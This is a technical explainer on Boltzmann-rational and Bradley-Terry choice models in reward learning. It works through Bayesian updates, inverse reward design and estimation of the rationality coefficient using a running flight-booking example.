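# Boltzmann-rational and Bradley-Terry models of human answers to reward queries

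## Questions about which reward is right, and a probability model of the answers

A Boltzmann-rational model is a probability model of how people choose. Each option has a reward, a number for how good it is by the person's own standards, and the probability that she picks it grows exponentially with that reward. She is most likely to pick the best option but sometimes picks a worse one. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with two options. Machine learning researchers use a person's choices and these models to infer her reward function, the rule that gives every outcome its reward, so that an artificial system can act on it.

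The system has to infer the reward function because people find it hard to write one down. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the examples of household robots and self-driving cars on busy streets, where a suitable formula is far from obvious. They add that even a formula that looks well defined can produce unexpected behaviour when conditions change. Learning from a record of the person's past behaviour removes the need to write a formula, but the record generally fits more than one reward function.

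Suppose an assistant books flights for a traveller whose past searches never returned a red-eye (an overnight flight). Two reward functions fit her bookings equally well. The first, r1, counts only price, at −1 per dollar. The second, r2, does the same but subtracts a further 3 for a red-eye. The two functions agree on the score of every flight in the record, so more data of the same kind can't show which is right. If a red-eye is cheaper than the daytime flight by less than 3 dollars, r1 ranks the red-eye higher and r2 ranks the daytime flight higher.

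This ambiguity is normal in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised the whole set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). It can also include several sensible ones. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave an example in which an expert keeps returning to one state, from which chance either keeps it there or moves it to one of two others. The expert may value the state it returns to, or it may value one of the other two and return only to get another try. They concluded that the learner (the system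 inferring the reward) needs a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one.

A learner in that position can ask. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a person can usually answer a question far more easily than she can demonstrate a task, and that she need not be good at the task herself. The assistant could put a reward query to the traveller, meaning a question whose answer bears on which candidate reward is right. Would she rather have A, a red-eye for 6 dollars, or B, a daytime flight for 8? (The fares are toy numbers, small enough to keep the arithmetic easy.)

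### Updating on an answer

Bayes' rule turns her answer into new probabilities for the candidates. Write P(r) for the learner's probability that r is the right reward before the answer, the prior. The probability afterwards, the posterior, is

$$P(r \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\text{answer} \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Everything the learner believes about human error sits in the factor P(answer | r), the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about experts in general: the framework accepts any model of the person, and each one simply supplies a different likelihood function.

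The crudest likelihood would have the respondent always pick the better option. Then an answer of B rules out r1 for good, and if she merely misread the departure time, no later answer can bring r1 back. The Boltzmann-rational model softens this. If she chooses from a set C of options, the probability that she picks option c is

$$P(c \mid r, \beta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

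Machine learning calls this function the softmax. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every option is equally likely whatever its reward, and as β goes to infinity all the probability moves to the best option. With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic function of the reward gap:

$$P(B \mid r, \beta) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(B) - r(A)])}$$

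The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward leaves them unchanged. Multiplying every reward by two has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β has no meaning until someone fixes the units of reward. Here the unit is a dollar, and at β = 1 the respondent picks the better of two flights 73 percent of the time when it is better by one dollar.

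| Candidate | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap, B minus A | P(B) at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (price only) | −6 | −8 | −2 | 0.119 |
| r2 (price and red-eye) | −9 | −8 | +1 | 0.731 |

If the assistant starts with even odds and the traveller answers B, the posterior probability of r2 is 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.119), or 0.860. An answer of A would instead have lowered it from 0.5 to 0.234. The answer B is about six times as likely under r2 as under r1, and the assistant's update depends only on that ratio.

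The update also changes which flight the assistant should book. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner with a posterior over rewards minimises its expected loss by acting as if the posterior's mean reward were the true one. Before the question, the mean penalty for a red-eye is 1.5 dollars, less than the 2 dollars A saves, so the assistant would book A. After the answer B, the mean penalty is 2.58 dollars, more than A saves, so the assistant books the daytime flight.

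When there are several answers, the learner multiplies their likelihoods, which assumes that the answers are independent given the reward. If the traveller answers B to the same query twice, the probability of r2 rises to 0.974. The second update is valid only if she considered the question afresh, because repeating a remembered answer adds no information.

### Where the exponential comes from

Ernst Zermelo studied the two-option formula in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In one common form, each item has a positive score, and its probability of winning a comparison is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. Setting each score to exp(β r) gives the formula above.

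In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the version for any number of options from a single axiom. As Rodríguez puts it in his notes on logit models (logit is the statisticians' name for the same formula), the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is in the choice set. If r1 is right and β = 1, the traveller prefers A to B at odds of 7.4 to 1, and adding a third flight must not change those odds. If v(c) is the odds of choosing c over a fixed reference option, the axiom makes v(c) the same in every set, so the probability of choosing c from any set is v(c) divided by the sum of the v's in that set. The axiom does not mention reward. The exponential comes from the modeller's further assumption that β r(c) is the logarithm of v(c), which is a substantive assumption when r has an independent meaning, such as dollars. The economist Gerard Debreu objected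 to the axiom in 1960, arguing that a new option that closely resembles an existing one should take its share mostly from that option.

Economists have a different story about the same formula. In the random-utility model the person always picks the option with the highest utility, but that utility is the reward r(c) plus a random term ε that the observer cannot see. Let each option have its own independent ε with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail to the right, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−βx)). Write w(c) for exp(β r(c)) and W for the sum of these over the set. The chance that every rival of c has utility below x is exp(−(W − w(c)) exp(−βx)). Multiply that by the probability density of c's own utility at x, and integrate over all x:

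$$P(c) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \beta\, w(c)\, e^{-\beta x} \exp\!\left(-W e^{-\beta x}\right) dx = \frac{w(c)}{W}$$

which is the softmax again. β now measures the spread of the hidden terms: their standard deviation is about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 the traveller's valuation of each flight wobbles by roughly 1.28 dollars. Train (2003), in *Logit*, a textbook chapter, credits this derivation to Marley, whose result Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. Train credits the converse to Daniel McFadden in 1974: if the choice probabilities have the logit form, the hidden terms must have this distribution. So the softmax is a commitment to one particular shape of noise.

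The two accounts explain an unexpected answer differently. The Nobel Prize (2018) site's background essay on McFadden's work explains that psychologists took individual choice to be random in itself, while McFadden took it to be deterministic and attributed the randomness to the analyst's lack of information. The difference hardly matters for predicting how many commuters will take the bus, but it matters a good deal for learning a reward function. If the traveller cares only about price and picks B through inattention, asking again will tend to correct the mistake. If she picks B because it lands at the airport nearer her house, she made no mistake and will give the same answer next time. The airport then belongs in the reward function, but neither r1 nor r2 includes it, and Bayes' rule can't add it because it only moves probability among the candidates already listed.

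Researchers in reward learning often prefer a third justification, based on the principle of maximum entropy. Under this principle, you choose the distribution that fits what you know and assumes as little else as possible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies it to a person who settles for good enough. Her expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount, and the maximum-entropy distribution with that shortfall is the Boltzmann-rational one, with β falling as the shortfall grows. In the flight query under r1, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 24 cents. The argument is elegant but unnecessary for a two-option query, because there the shortfall alone fixes the probability.

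### From watching behaviour to asking for comparisons

Researchers first used the formula in reward learning to model demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir modelled the expert as choosing each action in a state with probability proportional to exp(α Q*), where Q* is the total future reward of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α, their name for β, is the learner's confidence in the expert. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise reward and follows a rule that does not change with time. They tested the method on two simulated experts, neither of which was Boltzmann-rational. One was a learning program stopped short of the optimum, and the other was a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method still recovered rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

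A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, which changes the predictions. If three routes between two places are equally good and two of them share their first turning, the path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. The team fitted both models to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested them on 7,403 trips left out of the fitting. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 77.3 percent for the action model, a small but statistically significant gain.

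Comparisons came next. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and it grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which now plays a large part in training language models. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) describe how the choice model carried over almost unchanged, with the Boltzmann distribution now over two trajectories instead of all of them. They also observe that most of this work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or held it at a value chosen by rule of thumb. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes modeling people as Boltzmann-rational with a fixed β as the standard approach.

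### What the model takes for granted

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a replacement for Boltzmann rationality, warns that if the model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it will be impossible to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. That seems too strong for the flight query. Answer B favours r2 at every β above zero, so a wrong β changes only how far the odds move. Still, the figure of 0.860 depends on three assumptions, and some failures of these assumptions do more harm than making the figure inaccurate.

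The model uses one β for every question and every respondent, but the derivations don't guarantee that a single value fits them all. If the traveller with the average loss of 24 cents has the same average loss on a query where the flights differ by 1 dollar instead of 2, her β there is 1.16 instead of about 1. She may also tire or find some questions harder than others, and a different traveller may be more careless throughout. Estimating β from data helps only to the extent that there is a single value to estimate.

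The learner needs the correct choice set. Suppose the assistant asked nothing and only saw her book B, and the other flight on her screen was a daytime one for 9 dollars. Both candidates then give B a probability of 0.731, so the booking carries no information about red-eyes. An assistant that wrongly assumes A was on the screen will still update its probability for r2 to 0.860, even if she cares only about price.

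Finally, the respondent has to answer literally, which means picking the flight she would rather take, with some noise. People who know that a machine is learning from them may instead answer in order to teach it. The traveller would then choose the answer she expects to move the assistant towards her own reward, and her probabilities of saying B under r1 and r2 would no longer be 0.119 and 0.731.

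## Writing the likelihood for each form of question

The traveller has so far chosen between flights, and a reward function scores flights directly. Many answers have no reward of their own. If she tells the assistant "no more overnight flights", her answer is a sentence, and neither r1 nor r2 assigns a number to sentences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* handles such answers by adding a grounding function ψ to the softmax. It maps each possible answer to the behaviour by which the learner values it. That behaviour is a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions (booking one flight is a trajectory of a single step), or a probability distribution over trajectories ξ. The likelihood becomes

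$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

To write the likelihood for a new form of question, you name the choice set C and the grounding function ψ and substitute them.

When a person can switch off a robot halfway through a task, her choice set is pressing the button or doing nothing. Pressing the button grounds to the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is for the remaining time, and doing nothing grounds to the trajectory it was about to complete. The button press is therefore a comparison between two trajectories, so the Bradley-Terry formula applies. With a spoken instruction such as "avoid the rug", the choice set is everything she might have said, and ψ can give equal probability to every trajectory that obeys the instruction.

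Four forms of reward query fit the same formula:

| Question | Choice set | Grounding function |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two trajectories is better? | The two trajectories | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Which of these K trajectories is best? | The K trajectories | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Which of these reward functions should the system use? | The reward functions on offer | What the system does in the training environment when it optimises the chosen function |
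| What should these few weights be, with the rest fixed? | Every reward function with those fixed weights | What the system does in the training environment when it optimises the chosen function |

### Picking a trajectory

For two trajectories, the formula is the one the assistant has been using. Suppose the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features (measurable properties such as price). An error-free comparison then rules out the half of the possible weights under which the chosen trajectory is worse. If the human can make errors, that half keeps some probability.

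When the question asks for the best of K trajectories, the sum in the denominator runs over all K. Converting the answer into K − 1 separate comparisons, each won by the chosen trajectory, gives a different posterior. The conversion treats one choice as K − 1 independent choices, each with its own chance of error. If the query about A and B also includes a daytime flight for 9 dollars and the traveller picks B at β = 1, the probability of her answer is 0.114 under r1 and 0.576 under r2, so a prior of 0.5 on r2 rises to 0.835. Treating the answer as two comparisons, B over A and B over the new flight, gives 0.860.

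A demonstration is the same question with K as large as possible. The learner assumes that the person chose from every trajectory she could have produced, although nobody shows her a list. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, tested demonstrations against comparisons in a small simulated grid world with error-free answers. Five demonstrations ruled out more candidate rewards than five comparisons did. With unlimited answers, comparisons ruled out more, because a demonstration only shows that one trajectory beats its alternatives, while comparisons can also rank the alternatives among themselves.

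### Picking a reward function

Engineers already answer questions about reward functions whenever they write one for a system to optimise. Such a function is usually a proxy, a stand-in that worked in the situations the engineer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the system should treat the proxy as evidence about the true reward. They assumed that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true reward in the training environment. Write M for that environment, W for the set of proxies she could have chosen, and π(· | w, M) for the behaviour that proxy w produces in M. Then

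$$P(w \mid r, M) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid w, M)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{w' \in W} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid w', M)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

To evaluate the formula, the learner plans in M with each available proxy w to find the behaviour it produces, then scores that behaviour with the candidate reward r.

Suppose the assistant asks the traveller whether it should use r1 or r2, and the training environment consists of flights A (the red-eye for 6 dollars) and B (the daytime flight for 8 dollars). An assistant that optimises r1 books A, and one that optimises r2 books B, so her choice between reward functions is a choice between the two flights and has the same likelihoods as in the original query. If she picks r2, the probability of r2 rises from 0.5 to 0.860, as it did when she answered B. An assistant that treated her answer as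 certainly correct would set that probability to 1, but she was only judging what the two functions do with this pair of flights, and she may have misjudged even that.

The result also depends on how reliably the assistant follows a proxy, so the learner has to model the planner as well as the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the designer expects a noisy system that takes better trajectories exponentially more often. If the assistant books by a softmax with coefficient 1, optimising r2 gets her flight B only 73 percent of the time, and optimising r1 gets her B 12 percent of the time. The two proxies now differ less in value, so picking r2 is weaker evidence and the posterior reaches only 0.740.

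The denominator takes the most computation because it contains a term for every proxy the designer could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over only a sample of proxies. The other sums over trajectories instead, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The learner computes the behaviour that the proxy produces in training and treats it as β observed demonstrations. The rationality coefficient β then acts as a sample size, so assuming a more reliable designer is equivalent to assuming more demonstrations.

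### What the training environment leaves out

The likelihood depends on the candidate reward r only through the rewards that r assigns to trajectories possible in M. If two candidates assign the same reward to every such trajectory, each proxy has the same probability under both, so no answer can change the odds between them.

If the query offers a 9-dollar daytime flight instead of the red-eye, an assistant with either reward function books the 8-dollar flight. The traveller then has no reason to prefer one function to the other, so she picks each with probability one half whichever is right, and the posterior stays at 0.5. Repeating the query or asking a more careful respondent doesn't change this. If she picks r1, which has no red-eye penalty, the assistant learns nothing about whether she minds red-eyes.

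Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as a virtue of the method. In their example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and she never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her function literally will treat lava as carrying no penalty, while one that uses the likelihood above stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. They tested this in grid worlds where the training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The robot planned for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its posterior, and it entered lava much less often than a robot that optimised the proxy directly. The advantage shrank when the designer defined her proxy on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

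The experiment had no respondent, human or simulated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy uniformly at random in the simpler versions and fixed its values by hand in the harder ones, so the experiment supports the claim about missing terrain but does not test the softmax model of the designer's errors. The result also depends on the cautious planner. A robot that maximised expected reward would act on the posterior mean and ignore how uncertain it was about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will also avoid good ones, such as a pot of gold.

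### Small sets and second-best behaviour

Even features that appear in the training environment can stay undetermined. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) traced this to the size of the choice set, using a flight-booking example close to the one here. A designer who can choose any proxy will choose one that produces the best behaviour in training, so her answer identifies that behaviour but carries little information about how she ranks the others.

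For example, suppose A and B each have a layover, and add flight C, a nonstop red-eye for 7 dollars. The assistant already knows that the traveller would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover, so both candidates include that penalty. The rewards of A, B and C are −11, −13 and −7 under r1, and −14, −13 and −10 under r2, so C has the highest reward under both. If the traveller chooses from a list with one proxy for each possible booking, the probability that she picks the proxy that books C is 0.980 under r1 and 0.936 under r2. That answer lowers the probability of r2 only from 0.5 to 0.489.

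Now the assistant offers her only the original r1 and r2, neither of which has a layover penalty. She knows both are wrong. In this environment r1 books A and r2 books B, so she must choose between her two worst flights. Both have a layover, so the layover penalty cancels, and the gap between B and A is again −2 under r1 and +1 under r2. If she picks r2, the posterior is 0.860. Withholding every proxy that books C lets the assistant learn whether she minds red-eyes.

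Mindermann and colleagues also give a counting argument for small sets of options. Suppose that N proxies produce N different behaviours and the designer never errs. A question that offers all N has N possible answers, and repeating it only produces the same answer. Questions about pairs can reveal her complete ranking, which has N! possibilities, or 120 for five proxies. (A designer who does err reveals a little more when she answers the full question repeatedly, because she mistakenly chooses behaviours she nearly prefers more often than others.) Small sets also take less computation, because the denominator has one term per option. The learner can compute every proxy's behaviour in advance, so it needs no planning while the person waits.

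They evaluated the method in 2018 with simulated respondents on two tasks. In one, the system picks from 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it moves through a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The learner asked 20 questions about a single training environment. After each answer, the team planned with the posterior's mean reward in 100 unseen environments and measured regret, the true reward lost relative to planning with the true reward function. Most experiments used a million candidate rewards. The test of set size used 10,000 so the team could compute the full-set question exactly.

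In that test the learner chose its small sets at random. The full set did better on the first question, as expected, since it identifies the best behaviour directly, but small sets overtook it after as few as five questions. When the learner chose each set by how much information it expected to gain, it did better than with random sets, and the gap widened with more questions.

The appendix gives β = 0.5, both for generating the simulated answers and for the learner's inference. The learner therefore had an exactly correct model of its respondent, so the results show what small sets achieve without misspecification. The simulated answers were also less noisy than β = 0.5 might suggest. The weights ranged from −9 to 9 and the flight features came from a standard normal distribution, so by a rough calculation two random flights differ in reward by about 26 units on average. At β = 0.5, a respondent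 picks the worse of two such flights only about 3 percent of the time. Real designers could be far less reliable, and Mindermann and colleagues say β may need tuning for each application. They also assumed that people answer questions about large sets as accurately as questions about small ones. They suspected that real people do better with small sets, which would favour their method further, but they ran no user study.

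### Setting a few weights

Comparing two reward functions can be hard when they differ in many weights. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also tried feature queries, in which the person sets one to three weights and the system fixes the others. The choice set contains every reward function with those fixed weights, and the grounding function is the same as before. While the learner was searching for a query, they kept the sums finite by allowing nine values for one free weight, five for each of two free weights, or three for each of three.

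In the flight example, the assistant could fix the price weight at −1 and give the traveller a slider for the red-eye weight, with positions 0, −1, −3 and −4. If A and B are the only flights, the assistant books A at 0 and −1, and B at −3 and −4. If she chooses −3, her answer has the same likelihood as −4 would, because both book the same flight. Her answer is therefore evidence that she prefers B, but not that avoiding a red-eye is worth 3 dollars to her, and the posterior is again 0.860.

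The spacing of the slider's positions affects the posterior. If the positions are 0, −3, −4 and −5, three of the four book B. The same answer, −3, now has probability 0.096 under r1 and 0.297 under r2, and the posterior falls to 0.755. The formula counts slider positions as separate options even when they have the same effect, so a careless traveller is more likely to land on B by accident. Choosing the slider's positions therefore means making an assumption about her errors.

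The reward functions shown to the person can be simpler than the learner's candidates for the true reward. In one simulation, the true reward was quadratic, with terms for pairs of features, while the questions involved only linear functions. A learner with quadratic candidates still inferred the reward well, because each answer gives information about behaviour, which any candidate can score. A learner that wrongly assumed the true reward was linear became nearly certain but still had high regret. Its model of the respondent's errors was correct, but the true reward wasn't among its candidates.

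*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) had people set weights in this way, but did not test the softmax. Participants used sliders to tune the weights of a reward function, either once for a whole group of environments or separately for each. The learner combined the separate answers by multiplying their inverse-reward-design likelihoods. Thirty people did the task in grid worlds and sixty with a simulated robot arm. Averaged over the two studies, separate tuning took 51.4 percent less time than joint tuning and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments than using the jointly tuned function directly. Separate tuning still had lower regret when the learner treated the jointly tuned function as evidence instead of using it directly, so part of the gain came from dividing up the task.

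Ratner and colleagues showed participants the trajectory that the true reward produces and asked them to reproduce it. This let them measure regret, but because participants did not consult their own preferences, it removed one likely source of error, uncertainty about what one wants. Follow-up studies found the benefit mainly when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. The two procedures performed about equally when each environment contained two of the five terrain types or all five.

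### Asking in more than one environment

Choosing the proxies well cannot help with a feature that never appears in training, a limitation Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. Later work also varies the environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which uses a simplified driving simulator, the learner proposes new environments where the current proxy is likely to fail, and the designer revises the proxy until it works there too.

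Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, kept the small sets of reward functions but had the respondent answer each question separately in several environments. The learner updated on each answer in turn. In his simulations, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. The fastest version needed only one question, answered in ten environments, so a fair comparison must count answers, not questions. When the respondent instead gave one answer for a whole batch, based on total performance, the posterior did not settle on any reward function.

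Liampas also introduced new features with each batch, and the learner still reached the best performance after about 40 answers. In the meantime, a cautious planner kept the system away from states whose reward was uncertain, which made its early routes very conservative. He simulated all the answers using a probability model based on the true reward, so these experiments show no more than the 2018 ones about how people would answer.

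Larian and colleagues proved that the problem of missing features extends beyond proxies to every form of feedback in the framework. Suppose a change to the reward weights doesn't affect the comparison of any two trajectories in one environment but does in another. If the true weights change in this way, all feedback in the first environment stays the same, however much the learner collects, but a large enough change reverses some preference in the second. In the traveller's case, the change is to the red-eye penalty, and the first environment is a search that returned only daytime flights. Her assistant can get round this by making up a query that includes a red-eye, but a robot that can only ask about trajectories in its current room would need to be in a different room.

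They also tested a method that first selects environments and then selects the feedback within them. They used 50 layouts of a grid world and held out ten for testing. The method brought regret on the held-out layouts to zero, while the same amount of feedback spread at random left substantial regret. This is an upper bound on what a learner could achieve, because a teacher who knew the true reward made the selection and gave error-free feedback.

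### Combining different forms

A learner that has received several kinds of answer can multiply their likelihoods, just as it does with several answers of one kind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* illustrates this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. The learner began with 1,371 candidate weightings. A proxy that worked in two training environments ruled out many of them, but the remaining ones still disagreed about what to do in two new environments. After one corrected trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining candidates produced the right trajectory in all four environments. This example assumes that every answer is free of errors. When answers can contain errors, each form of question has its own choice set, grounding function and β in the product. Each form needs its own β because a person who reliably picks the better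 of two flights may be much less reliable when she has to work out what a reward function would book.

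## Estimating the rationality coefficient, and what a wrong value does

In every likelihood so far, someone simply chose the value of β. β is not identifiable from the respondent's answers alone, because they depend on it only through its product with the reward gap. If the traveller picks the daytime flight 73 percent of the time, she may have a β of 1 and a gap of 1 dollar, or a β of 10 and a gap of 10 cents. Repeating the question gives a more precise estimate of the 73 percent but doesn't separate β from the gap.

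### Fixing the scale of the reward

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a calibration reward, meaning a reward function it already knows, to estimate β. This is true when the scale of the reward is completely unconstrained. In the flight example the scale is fixed, because r1 and r2 both subtract 1 for every dollar. The assistant can ask about two daytime flights whose prices differ by 2 dollars. Their rewards differ by 2 under both r1 and r2, so the answers give information only about β.

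It can even estimate β from questions about red-eyes if it varies the fares, since a single fare difference gives one equation with two unknowns, β and the red-eye penalty. Suppose the traveller picks the daytime flight 73 percent of the time when it costs 2 dollars more than the red-eye, and 27 percent of the time when it costs 4 dollars more. Her log-odds of picking the daytime flight are +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. They fall by 2 when the fare difference rises by 2 dollars, so β is 1. They reach zero at a difference of 3 dollars, so the red-eye penalty is 3 dollars.

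When the reward has no natural unit, researchers impose one. In the simulations of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, every candidate reward function has a weight vector of length 1, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. It does change the softmax probabilities, so after this rescaling β measures both how much the respondent cares and how careful she is.

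The rescaling can also change how strongly an answer favors one candidate over another. The weights of r1 (1 for price, 0 for a red-eye) already have length 1, while those of r2 (1 and 3) have length 3.16. If the assistant rescales both to length 1, the gap between flights A and B stays at 2 under r1 but shrinks from 1 to 0.32 under r2. At β = 1, answer B then raises the probability of r2 to 0.829 instead of 0.860.

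Absolute judgements can supply a unit too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that learns a mean reward and a noise level for every response of a language model. Comparisons alone do not determine the joint scale of the mean and the noise. The paper proves that two anchors determine it. An anchor is the probability that a response's reward exceeds a fixed threshold. The distance between the two thresholds sets the unit of reward, as dollars do for the traveller.

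Estimating a single β also requires β to be the same for every question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if each pair of options can have its own β, the choice frequencies fit any reward function that ranks each pair the way most answers do.

### Estimating β from calibration answers

Suppose the learner knows the reward function that the respondent is pursuing. Write g<sub>i</sub> for the gap between the better and the worse option in question i, and let y<sub>i</sub> be 1 if she picks the better one and 0 if she doesn't. The log-likelihood of n answers is

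$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, y_i\, \beta g_i - \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta g_i}\right) \right]$$

Its derivative is zero when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, y_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i}{1 + e^{-\beta g_i}}$$

The left side adds up the gaps in the questions she got right, and the right side is the total that the model expects. The right side rises steadily with β, so there is at most one solution, and that solution is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If every question has the same gap g and she gets k of n right, it has a closed form:

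$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{g} \ln \frac{k}{n-k}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{g\sqrt{n\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}}, \quad \hat p = \frac{k}{n}$$

Suppose the traveller answers 20 questions about daytime flights that differ by 2 dollars and picks the cheaper one 17 times. The estimated rationality coefficient is 0.87 with a standard error of 0.31, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.25 to 1.48. That range is wide for this purpose, because the answer B to the original query raises r2 to 0.60 at the lower end and to 0.94 at the upper end.

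If she gets all 20 right, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the estimate is infinite. The assistant would then treat her next answer as certain, which 20 answers can't justify. This happens often with careful respondents. Someone whose β is 2 gets all 20 right about 70 percent of the time. The usual remedy is a prior on β. With an exponential prior of mean 1, the most probable value is 1.83 after 20 correct answers and 0.78 after 17. The prior strongly affects both figures, so it should be based on evidence. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting many kinds of feedback, suggests using measured values from earlier studies as priors for later ones.

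Calibration questions with tiny or huge reward gaps are of little use for estimating β, because at almost any β the answers are close to coin flips when the gap is tiny and almost always correct when it is huge. The standard error of the estimate is smallest when β times the gap is about 2.4, where the respondent is right 92 percent of the time. Even then, 20 answers leave a standard error of about a third of β, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 230 answers.

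### Estimating β without a known reward

The simplest alternative is to keep the usual default of β = 1. If the learner can rescale the reward to fit the answers, this only chooses a unit, and the learned reward is measured in multiples of the respondent's noise. If the scale is already fixed, for example because the candidate reward functions are in dollars, setting β to 1 assumes something about how often the respondent makes mistakes. When two kinds of answers share one reward function, only one of their two β values can set the unit, so setting the other to 1 is also an assumption about mistakes.

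A more careful learner can infer β together with the reward. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option but don't test it. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on r1 and r2 and considers β values of 0.2, 1 and 5 equally likely. If the traveller answers A, the assistant favours r1 by 3.4 to 1, whereas an assistant certain that β is 5 would favour it by 149 to 1. The joint learner is more cautious because it allows that r2 may be right and that she errs often. If she then considers the query afresh and answers B, the probability that β is 5 falls from one third to less than 1 percent. Joint inference doesn't solve the identifiability problem. When the reward's scale is free, the data determine only the product of β and the gap, and the estimate of each depends on the priors.

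Respondents who share a reward function offer another route. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give all of them the same pair of options. If P is the probability that a particular respondent picks the worse one, then

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right) = \beta \times \text{gap}$$

The gap is the same for everyone, so dividing one respondent's result by another's gives the ratio of their β values. If the traveller picks the worse flight 27 percent of the time, and her husband, who has the same preferences, picks it 12 percent of the time, the formula gives 1 for her and 2 for him, so his β is twice hers whatever the gap is. To get the β values themselves, the learner needs to know the gap for this one pair.

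Freedman and colleagues tested the estimate on two simulated respondents with β values of 0.01 and 1, using 1,000 steps of random questions and actions. They rescaled each pair of estimates so that the larger was 1, and over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, though they call the result accurate. The rescaling removes the error from the larger estimate, so nearly all of it falls on the other respondent, whose true value is 0.01. Someone who answers practically at random can therefore look a quarter as reliable as the good respondent. The procedure would tell the two respondents apart but would estimate the difference between them poorly.

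The team wanted the estimates for a system that decides whom to ask and when. In its main simulated task, the system recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which kinds of papers are relevant. It earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. The designers gave the system every professor's β for that experiment, so the result doesn't depend on estimating β. They also noticed that a less reliable professor can be more useful. If β is known, the frequency of a professor's mistakes shows how much better one option is than the other, whereas a professor who never errs reveals only which option is better.

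Usually, only some of the crowd workers answer a given question. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate a separate β for each worker and a reward for each item. Their algorithm alternates between holding the rewards fixed, while it assigns a higher β to workers whose choices agree with those rewards, and holding the β values fixed, while it re-estimates the rewards with more weight on the reliable workers. To fix the scale, it standardizes the rewards to mean zero and standard deviation one after every round.

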